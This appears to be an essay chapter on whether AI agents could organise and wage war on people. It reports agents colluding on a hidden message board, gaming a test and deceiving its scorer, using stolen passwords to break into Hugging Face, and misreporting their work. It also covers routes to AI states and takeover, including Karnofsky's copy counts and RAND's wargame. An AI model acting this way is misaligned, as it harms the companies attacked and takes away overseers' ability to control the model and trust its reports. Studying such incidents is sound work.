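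In September 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, was not safe enough to release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model took actions that testers had not authorised, without checking with them, and was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done.

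These failures also fit the pursuit of a task by any means, and OpenAI's explanation suggests that this comes from the model's persistence. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when the first approach fails. If its training doesn't also teach it which obstacles to respect, it may treat a locked system or a person's refusal as another problem to solve.

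Omohundro's argument does not require a machine to hate the people who control it, so this offers limited reassurance to anyone worried about rebellion. The danger would grow if developers gave such agents tasks lasting months or years, because people would have much more time to object and the agents would lose more by giving way.

Astra's inaccurate reports also make the four readings harder to tell apart. Investigators rely heavily on a model's written reasoning and its account of what it did, but Lynch and colleagues caution that the written reasoning may not reflect why the model acted. If a model misreports its actions, investigators have to reconstruct them from independent records, and even complete records would not reveal its motive.

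## Whether AI agents make their own rules and act together

A single agent that breaks a rule can do serious damage, but it can't fight a war against humanity alone unless it is overwhelmingly powerful. The war scenario usually needs many agents with a common goal and a way to divide the work. Until 2026, most of the evidence on whether agents would organise like this came from games and simulations. In July of that year, about 700 agents attacked the company Hugging Face together, although no person had told them to.

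### From a strike to a state

Goldstein considers the objection that AIs could not threaten humanity without a government of their own, and describes how they might form one. They could begin with strikes at companies that employ AI workers. They might then pool their money to pay for things that benefit all of them, such as research that makes AIs more capable, and vote online on what to do next. Next, they could protect one another by funding a police force to defend them against hostile people and rogue AIs. If the force became strong enough to hold off a small state, AIs could levy taxes and punish those who refused to pay. Cryptocurrencies would let them do this without human banks, and they could use cyberattacks to punish their own members. Goldstein thinks a very large AI corporation could also grow powerful enough to rival a state.

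This route would give people a good deal of warning. A strike by AI workers would be hard to miss, and the employer could respond by switching to another model.

Goldstein also argues that a war doesn't require an AI government. In a civil war, people and AIs would be like two ethnic groups in the same country, and AI guerrillas could disrupt a human government without much central direction. He thinks such a war would most likely start because existing states keep AIs as slaves, which would give the AIs a strong motive to revolt. The AIs would then need only enough organisation to agree on some rules, divide up the work and keep going when some of them stopped.

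### How a group settles on a rule

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language models can agree on a rule without a leader. They used the naming game, in which a program repeatedly picks two agents at random and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they don't, both lose 50. Each agent remembers only its last five games. The researchers did not tell the agents that they belonged to a group, and rewarded them only for matching their partner.

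Groups of 24 agents still ended up using a single letter. Three of the four models tested did so by the fifteenth round, and the least advanced took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed about as quickly. In one set of tests, agents kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time after matching their partner's, and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after failing to match. A letter that gets slightly ahead therefore tends to keep spreading.

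Testing the agents one at a time would not have shown which letter would win. When the choice was between Q and M, agents using Meta's Llama 3.1 model picked M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game, which is not statistically different from chance. By the third game the figure was 56.3 per cent. After two failed games, agents that had tried M and then Q went back to M in 85 per cent of cases, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q in only 45 per cent. Small differences like these pushed the group towards M. A developer could therefore release a biased group of agents after testing each one and finding no bias.

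Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the group, or one agent in 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any pressure. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. A few such agents might therefore be able to change the habits of a very large group, but nobody could safely predict the number needed from experiments on a different model.

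These results fall short of showing that AI agents could organize a rebellion. Every group consisted of copies of one model, and it made no difference to any agent which letter won. Each agent gained by choosing the same letter as the others, just as drivers gain by keeping to the same side of the road. An army, by contrast, needs its members to follow rules that some of them would be better off breaking.

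### Simulated societies and Moltbook

In 2024, the company Altera ran Project Sid, an experiment that put AI agents into the video game Minecraft, where they were subject to a tax law and could vote to change it. When the researchers added agents that campaigned against the tax, the others voted to lower it and paid less. But people had written the original law, set up the vote and supplied the campaigners. The experiment shows that agents can work within institutions that people design for them, which is easier than founding their own.

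Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in 2026, was much larger and had no experimenter in charge. Agents post, comment and vote in forums on different topics. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as the largest lasting society of agents open to public view, with more than two million registered, and says no human users take part in the interaction.

That last claim is doubtful. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz that calls Moltbook, which Meta bought in March 2026, "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". Wiz had found an exposed database with millions of the keys that programs use to log in, and anyone with an agent's key might have been able to post in its name. An agent's owner can also tell it what to write. A Moltbook post calling for a machine uprising could therefore come from an agent acting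 on its own, an agent following its owner's instructions, or a person playing a joke, and readers could not tell which from the text. The number of registered agents doesn't show how much of the content people prompted either, so Moltbook is poor evidence of what agents want.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack of July 2026 is much better evidence, because investigators could read what the agents wrote while planning it. The fullest account of how the agents worked together is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records of about 1,300 agents.

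The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI says its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but according to its technical report, agents began leaving notes for one another during training in May. One that needed a missing file posted a message on an internal service that agents used for downloading software, asking any other agent to upload the file. Others soon found the message and added their own. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. In late June, responders to a security alert traced unusual activity to agents using the service as a message board, but on-call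 staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents then overloaded the service and it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it in early July, unintentionally erasing the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

The agents had a new message board within about a day. METR traces the main one to an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. The agent had concluded that the task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

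In a summary of the investigation under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents took less than four hours to develop a way to cheat that would produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to deceive it. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their flags at once.

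A second agent with the same task soon became the main organiser. It had a much larger budget, so it could run for longer, and it received notes from PHASEONE10841. METR estimates that the new organiser sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents looked for others with little time left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably end the recruits' chances of passing. When one agent tried to put off an experiment it had promised to take part in, another reminded it of the promise and argued that the results would "save hundreds". The first agent appears to have given in.

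The agents targeted Hugging Face because it stores large amounts of AI data, and they were looking for records from other runs of the test. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face passwords that people had left exposed on the internet. Early the next day the same agent found a way to read files from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. By that afternoon, about 60 per cent of the traffic on the board concerned the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

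The attack slowed early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Agents then gained control of part of OpenAI's research network, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had by then already reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

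### Why so many joined

METR found that most of the agents were looking for information about the scorer, not for the answers to the test, as early accounts had assumed. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other runs. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

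Loyalty to the group also played a part, since 21 of the 100 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. METR saw little sign of agents taking others' discoveries without contributing, and many shared methods that didn't help with their own tasks. Helping often required little sacrifice, though. Agents that had already seen a cheated flag believed the scorer would fail them, so they had little to lose by volunteering for a risky experiment. One agent that still had a chance of passing set up an experiment that would have helped the others, then decided it was too risky and deleted it minutes before submitting its work.

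The agents' written reasoning contradicts Fortune's (2026) report that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". METR found that the agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One continued because its task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent had not been trying to break things and had behaved somewhat cautiously, which may be a fair description of how the intrusion looked from the company's side.

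OpenAI thinks agents got into the habit of communicating during training that allowed them to delegate work to one another, and it found that unauthorised messages became more common as training went on. Agents were also too ready to accept instructions from other agents. In one case, an agent stopped because it recognised it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

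### What the other agents did

Very few agents refused to take part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that were already established on the board and still active at the time, over 90 per cent joined. About 500 of the 1,200 agents that used the board took no part, but many of these had probably stopped running before the attack started. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, but most never used the board, so their absence is not evidence about their principles.

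Some agents objected. OpenAI quotes several that saw what was happening and left, including one that called it "clearly unethical". A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. METR describes an agent that kept using stolen passwords but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because it thought that would be wrong.

None of the 1,300 agents told a human. METR searched its records and found only between three and six that considered it. Some thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Nearly all the agents were copies of the same model, so their choices were not independent. If they had been, the result would suggest that fewer than about one in 400 agents would tell a human in such conditions.

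*Might Law Save Us from Uncaring AI* argues that robots would report a plot against people. The agents' silence in July counts against this. They had no reason to report, since nobody had offered them a reward for it or threatened to punish them for keeping quiet. Developers could make reporting more likely by giving agents an easy way to contact a person and training them to use it.

METR's findings have limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, and METR and OpenAI agreed on its seven questions, most of which resemble ones METR had published earlier. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, though METR says the report notes any removal that mattered to its conclusions. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to do most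 of the reading. They did not catch the model lying, but it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the classification of the agents' motives.

### A convention, a plan and a law

Agents could share three kinds of rule, and only the third would amount to a legal order of their own. The first is a convention, which is a common way of doing something, such as choosing the same letter. The second is a plan that assigns jobs for one task and ends with the task. The third is a rule that agents would follow even against human law, because they thought it had more authority over them.

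The Hugging Face agents developed conventions quickly. When the board became crowded, one agent set up a mailbox for its own messages, but no other agent wrote to it. A few hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others copied it. After an agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began adding digital signatures to their messages to prove who had sent them. A later group of agents found the board and adopted the practice after many of the agents that had started it were gone.

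The agents also made plans, with rules about who could do what. An agent could claim a piece of work, post "HOLD" to make others wait, or post "VETO" to stop a proposal. In one team, only one agent was supposed to change a shared file. When the file vanished and that agent did not respond, another agent looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The first agent later returned and thanked it. At other times the rules had little effect. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when none replied, while others ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way.

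There is much less evidence that agents treated their rules as superior to human law. METR's closest example is an agent that had gained access to a cloud service. It concluded that it was free to look around because there were no holds and the board had not forbidden it to use the access elsewhere. It checked whether the group allowed this, but not whether the service's owner did. In another case, the group enforced a human standard. An agent asked for consent to email a researcher for access to some data, another agent vetoed the request as manipulation, and the first complied.

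None of these agents claimed that the board outranked the law. They were also trying to get a good mark on a test that people had set, which would be an unlikely goal for agents rebelling against people. In terms of the three ways of standing against the law described at the start, they broke rules, and a few began looking to the group for permission, but they did not dispute people's right to make rules. This is only partly reassuring, because a group that asks only its own members for permission can ignore people's wishes without ever deciding to reject them.

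Goldstein's path to an AI government gives another way of measuring how far the agents had got:

| Stage | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joint action | About 700 agents attacked one company |
| Pooled resources | Agents shared tools, passwords and research |
| Collective decisions | Assignments, holds and vetoes, which agents often ignored |
| Mutual protection | Signatures against impersonation, but no police force |
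| Taxes and government | None |

The agents were organised enough for something like a short guerrilla campaign, but they had no cause that would have kept them together after the test, and they depended entirely on computers that OpenAI could switch off.

### Would they form one side?

The agents in July had unusually good reasons to cooperate. They were all taking the same test, and a way of fooling the scorer would have helped every one of them without hurting the others. If only the best tenth could have passed, an agent that shared its discoveries would have been helping its rivals, and the board might have stayed almost empty. Agents that bargain for competing companies or guide missiles for opposing armies are rivals in this way. Their makers train them differently and their owners give them conflicting goals, so they have no obvious reason to unite merely because they are all AIs.

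Many AIs would also be working for people. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this comparison after the incident and had used what it learned to improve its monitoring, which weakens the claim. Still, a conspiracy among AIs is easier to catch when other machines can read their reasoning.

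A war would not require all AIs to unite. A single developer can run a huge number of copies of one model, and copies may find it easy to work together. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack came from one internal OpenAI model, and almost all the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too brief to make sense, perhaps because the sender and the reader had the same training and similar tasks. A copy can also predict what the others will do from what it would do itself. In a stag hunt, this could make copies more confident than strangers that the others will cooperate.

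But similar agents can still disagree, as the ignored requests to pause show, and their similarity can also help people. If a change in training makes one copy refuse to join an attack, it will probably make most of them refuse. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to break into computer systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Before the agents began signing their messages, anyone with access to the board could also post under any name, so a person who found it in time could have posted "HOLD", and some of the agents might have obeyed.

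People disagree about how much to infer from this. One of the investigators, in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. A reader replies that the explanation may be simpler, since agents trying very hard to finish a task will find it useful to communicate and hide information. Both could be right, because agents that work together only to finish a task can still do what 700 of them did in July.

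The July attack does not show whether agents from different developers would cooperate, because both models came from OpenAI. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. Ashery and colleagues propose experiments with groups that mix different models, which would be a safer way to find out than waiting for another attack.

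## Whether machines could fight, and how governments would respond

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had only software and stolen passwords. To fight a war, AIs would have to seriously harm people who were fighting back, and keep running while people tried to stop them.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could defeat humanity even if they were no cleverer than people. People who expect such a defeat usually have a superintelligence in mind. Karnofsky instead imagines an AI that has no body but can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever builds the first one could use the amount of computing that went into training to run several hundred million copies for about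 a year each.

Round figures, which are not Karnofsky's, show where such a number comes from. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. Each copy would use about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations a year, so the computing used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing, there would still be 3 million, more than serve in the American armed forces and reserves together.

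Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow quickly from there. They could earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on the same chips, until there were billions of them. He thinks people should worry about such a population for the same reason they would worry about a huge number of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

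He assumes that the AIs would work together to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they would succeed. He argues that a balance of power fails if the AIs side with one another, even if so many companies and governments have AI that no single attacker could prevail. He expects some warning signs but doubts that people could count on them. Rebels in a civil war mostly avoid hopeless attacks, then start fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together.

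The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the AIs would rebel together. If 30 million of 300 million AIs rebelled and the rest stayed loyal, the rebels would face 270 million AIs as well as humanity. There is little evidence yet that AIs working for rival owners would cooperate as the July agents did.

AIs could also be weak despite their numbers if they all ran in data centres. Karnofsky accepts that if their intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers. The AIs would first need somewhere safe to run. He thinks they could get it by recruiting human allies or hiding what they were doing on a company's computers, or because people had already put them in charge of weapons.

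### Robots, weapons and networks

Some of the robots an AI could use as bodies already exist. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), estimates that millions of robots are in use around the world, including driverless cars, drones, and household and business robots. The estimate combines market data, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drone sales. It is only a rough count, and it is a worse guide to how much harm the robots could do, because it counts a small camera drone the same as a car.

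Vermeer and colleagues worry most about flaws shared by many robots, which might let an attacker give them all malicious instructions at once. In the paper's most detailed example, hijacked machines attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, endangering the million people who live or work nearby and disrupting a third of US container shipping capacity. Most of the attackers in the paper are human criminals, terrorists or hostile states, and a robot that obeys its hijacker is not rebelling, but a misaligned AI could use the same flaw.

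Vermeer and colleagues also say that in most settings the benefits of robots probably outweigh the risks, and that existing security practices could reduce the risks if people applied them properly. They recommend building robots for particular jobs where possible. A machine that can only sort parcels is much less useful to an attacker than one with legs, hands and a powerful computer on board. But customers may prefer the more capable machine, and the researchers found few if any restrictions that would not hurt a country's competitiveness.

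Armed forces are acquiring machines built to fight. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills from June 2026 aim to preserve human judgement and accountability as this happens, but Congress had not passed them by late November. An AI that took control of a fleet of military drones would be far more dangerous than one that took control of delivery drones, although armies presumably guard their drones better.

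AIs have shown the most ability in attacking computers. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported that people across the industry and government regarded Anthropic's Mythos model as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to get into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. The break-ins of 2026 partly support this view, since agents got into real organisations, sometimes without anyone noticing. They are weaker evidence that an AI could keep control of the systems it broke into, because Hugging Face shut out the last of its attackers about two days after they first got in.

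### What machines need from people

An AI that beat every army would still need electricity. People run the power stations, repair the lines and deliver fuel for the backup generators, and without these workers a data centre might last only days. The AI would also need people to replace broken parts, and it would need new chips as old ones wore out. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories that rely on specialised machines and materials from many countries, so a war that wrecked world trade would cut off the supply.

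These needs become urgent at very different speeds. If a tenth of an AI's chips failed every year and it could get no new ones, it would still have 59 per cent after five years and 35 per cent after ten. An AI could therefore win a war first and rebuild the chip industry later, but it would have to secure its power supply before the war began.

Automation would gradually let machines do all this themselves, but the share of work that robots do may be a misleading guide to their independence. If keeping a data centre running takes a hundred kinds of job and robots can do 99 of them, the people who do the last one can still stop it. The machines' dependence might therefore seem secure for decades and then end within a year or two. They would also depend on particular workers rather than on humanity as a whole. An AI that needed a thousand technicians would have to pay, deceive or threaten only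 those thousand people, and everyone else's refusal would make no difference.

As machines become able to operate with less human help, people will probably rely on them more. A city that uses AI mainly to write emails can cut the power to its data centres with little harm. If AI also ran the city's hospitals, food deliveries and water supply, cutting the power could kill many of the people the shutdown was meant to protect. Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots had taken over most repair work, a country might have too few trained people to fix the damage after an attack.

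An AI's dependence on people limits what it can gain from a war more than it limits the damage it can do. An AI with long-term plans therefore has a strong reason to wait until robots can maintain the power stations. Dependence gives much less protection against an AI that expects to be switched off tomorrow, or one that is pursuing a short task and hasn't considered who will repair the grid afterwards.

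### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In the scenario for RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, agents have begun to reduce this dependence by taking over factories. Smith and colleagues published the results in October 2025. Fifty people in four groups played the scenario in separate two-hour sessions over two months from spring 2025. According to the report, 17 of the players were current or former US government officials and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The members of the fourth group were all officials, while the third group had only one official among its twelve members.

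The players acted as the president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible.

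In the second turn, a week later, the government has confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

The players disagreed over whom to blame, and the response depended heavily on the answer. Those who suspected China saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation.

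How sure a government should be before it acts depends on the harm a wrong response would do and the harm of waiting. Suppose (the figures are not RAND's) that a wrong response does 100 units of harm, the right one does no extra harm, and waiting for better evidence does 30. Acting on a best guess is then worthwhile only if the government is more than 70 per cent sure. If waiting does 60 units of harm, perhaps because another attack is coming, just over 40 per cent is enough, and a government that acts at that point will be wrong more often than right. The players behaved in much this way. Smith and colleagues report that uncertainty about further attacks made them more inclined to respond aggressively.

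The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

In all four runs the players wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were vulnerable, which infrastructure to disconnect first, or what else would stop working if they did. They would have needed help from the companies that made and operated the machines, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical off-switches into such products, because an AI that controlled a robot's software might ignore a command sent through that software. Others raised concerns about security and civil rights.

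The AI's silence in the second turn created a separate difficulty, because the players had to guess its goals. They said they needed to understand its motives and psychology better before they could communicate with it. Without that understanding, they could not have known what bargain it would accept or how it would interpret a threat, and Goldstein fears that misjudgements of this sort could cause a war. The players also wanted rules of engagement for an opponent that exists in computer networks, since nobody had written any.

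Communicating with other people might also have been hard. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telephone and internet systems, which the government would need to coordinate with companies and allies. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would smash equipment needed to end the crisis.

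### What the players could not test

An exercise like this can show what experienced people would want to know in a crisis but don't. Smith and colleagues recommend games for problems where nobody yet knows which factors matter. Some of the findings are better supported than others. The wish for targeted shutdown and for a way to reach China came up in every run, among both officials and analysts, but only one group warned about compromised communications.

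RAND's designers decided that the attack would succeed, that the agents would spread worldwide, and that they would stay silent, so the exercise provides no evidence about how likely a robot insurgency is or whether AI agents could carry one out. Many players thought a rogue AI that had spread this far might be nearly impossible to stop, but they were responding to the scenario they had been given. They might have been much more hopeful if the agents had occupied only three data centres.

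The game also cannot show what a government would really do. Nobody's career or family was at risk, two hours is very little time to plan a war, and players were free to act unlike any real official. They asked for many new capabilities without paying for them or finding out whether they would work. Smith and colleagues plan to address part of this by giving future players some of those capabilities, such as rapid attribution, and seeing whether they help.

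One problem from the exercise, identifying who was responsible for an attack, has since occurred in real incidents. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government knew at first that AI agents had broken into its systems. The delay in finding out did little harm because nobody had died in either case and no foreign army was an obvious suspect.

### Ways to strike back

In the second turn every group wanted to counterattack and was unsure how. The players suggested measures that ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment over an area. In each run, some also argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI. The costs and weaknesses of these options are fairly easy to see:

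| Option | Cost to people | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate infected data centres | Loss of the services they provide | Copies may be running elsewhere |
| Shut down digital systems nationwide | Disruption of transport, payments, water and power | The AI may already control the systems that carry out the shutdown |
| Use electromagnetic pulse weapons | Damage to hospitals, vehicles and the grid | Shielded or distant machines would survive |
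| Send other AIs to hunt it | Another powerful AI gains wide access to networks | The defending AIs may lose, or stop obeying |

Every option is harder to carry out when an AI has many copies. If it is running in 100 places and each strike has a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of removing every copy is only about 37 per cent, assuming the strikes succeed or fail independently. A country acting alone also could not clear computers abroad without attacking them.

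But people may not need to destroy every copy. A copy that survived on a single forgotten server would have lost its factories, its money and most of its computing power, and people could win by keeping it weak. Karnofsky is less optimistic, because he thinks a modest base, safe from shutdown, might be enough for AIs to regain their strength. Whether people could keep an AI weak depends largely on whether they could find it before it recovered.

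The more drastic options would also cause some of the same damage as an attack. A nationwide shutdown, for example, would stop the water pumps just as an attack on them would. Such a measure makes sense only if the AI would otherwise do something worse, and in RAND's scenario nobody knew what the AI intended. An AI could exploit this by provoking a government into wrecking its own infrastructure.

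Preparation is cheaper and more likely to help. The players in all four runs wanted backups for essential services such as food, finance and health care. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week can survive a cyberattack, and it also gives the government more freedom to switch off computer systems. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for resilience more broadly. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life because people are adding unpredictable agents to systems already too complex to understand fully. He argues that countries which recover well could overtake rivals that developed advanced AI first.

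Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies using AI said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. If a government ordered every firm to shut down a particular kind of agent immediately, many would probably not know where theirs were running.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Players in all four RAND exercises wanted a private line to China for discussing a rogue AI, set up well before they needed it. The two governments have since agreed to create something similar.

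Earlier talks between the United States and China had gone badly. The Los Angeles Times describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says that China naturally sees American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. Still, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. They resumed talks about an emergency channel in May 2026, after Mythos alarmed both governments.

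The United States and China announced the channel in September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical statements, which describe a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American statement uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

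Two months later, details about the channel were still missing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

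Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced a further agreement, saying that people should be involved in any military decision AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not explain what counts as major. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

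This promise would do more to prevent an accidental war between the two countries than to stop a rebellion, because a rogue AI would not ask for approval before firing. It could also help against rebellion if engineers built it into the hardware, so that a weapon physically can't fire until a person acts. An AI that seized such a weapon would gain much less.

The incident channel is closer to what RAND's players had in mind, but governments can report only what they know. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach for about four weeks before it told Australia, and a hotline between presidents would not have helped during that time unless OpenAI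 had told its own government.

The two sides would also have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report. Triolo suggests reporting when an agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would probably lead to frequent messages about minor break-ins, which might at least give the people at each end practice in using the channel. If only serious harm were reported, the channel might go unused for years and then be needed in a serious incident by people who had never used it.

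A government might not believe even a prompt message. If an American AI attacked Chinese power stations, Washington would say that it had lost control of the system, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack, so the message alone should not change Beijing's mind. Bessent has already shown how easily officials can suspect the other country. Frudd quotes his claim, made in the interview where he announced the agreement on military AI, that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, although the best-documented attacks of 2026 came from American ones.

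To be convincing, a government could hand over the agents' records and a working copy of the model, but that would give a rival some of its most valuable secrets. It could instead shut down its own data centres before asking the other side to act, but that would be very expensive. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Relations were already strained in November, when the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

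## Whether such a war could end humanity, and how likely it is

A war with AIs could be the worst disaster in history without ending humanity. The Second World War killed roughly 3 per cent of the people alive at the time, and the survivors rebuilt within a generation. If a war killed 10 per cent of people today, more than 800 million would die and more than seven billion would survive.

### Recovery, subjection or extinction

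Humanity could recover from such a war, fall permanently under AI control, or die out. Only the last two outcomes would be existential catastrophes. A war that destroyed half the world's cities would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt them, even if rebuilding took two centuries.

Subjection is harder to define than extinction. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three forms of it. In domination, AIs have power over people that they have no legitimate claim to. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to find food and shelter, form relationships and build good lives. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over where civilisation is heading. People could suffer one without the others. For example, an AI government that kept everyone comfortable but made every major decision itself would disenfranchise people without incapacitating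 them.

Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AIs to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting this speculative. But he points out that disenfranchisement would make extinction more likely, because people who care about humanity's survival would no longer make many of the decisions that affect it.

A war might also end in a stalemate. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes an AI with so many backup copies that people could destroy them all only by shutting down the internet, or one with weapons so powerful that continuing to fight would be ruinous. People might then share power with it. Carlsmith doubts that this would last, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power. So people might not know for decades whether they had survived the war with their future intact.

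### RAND's study of extinction

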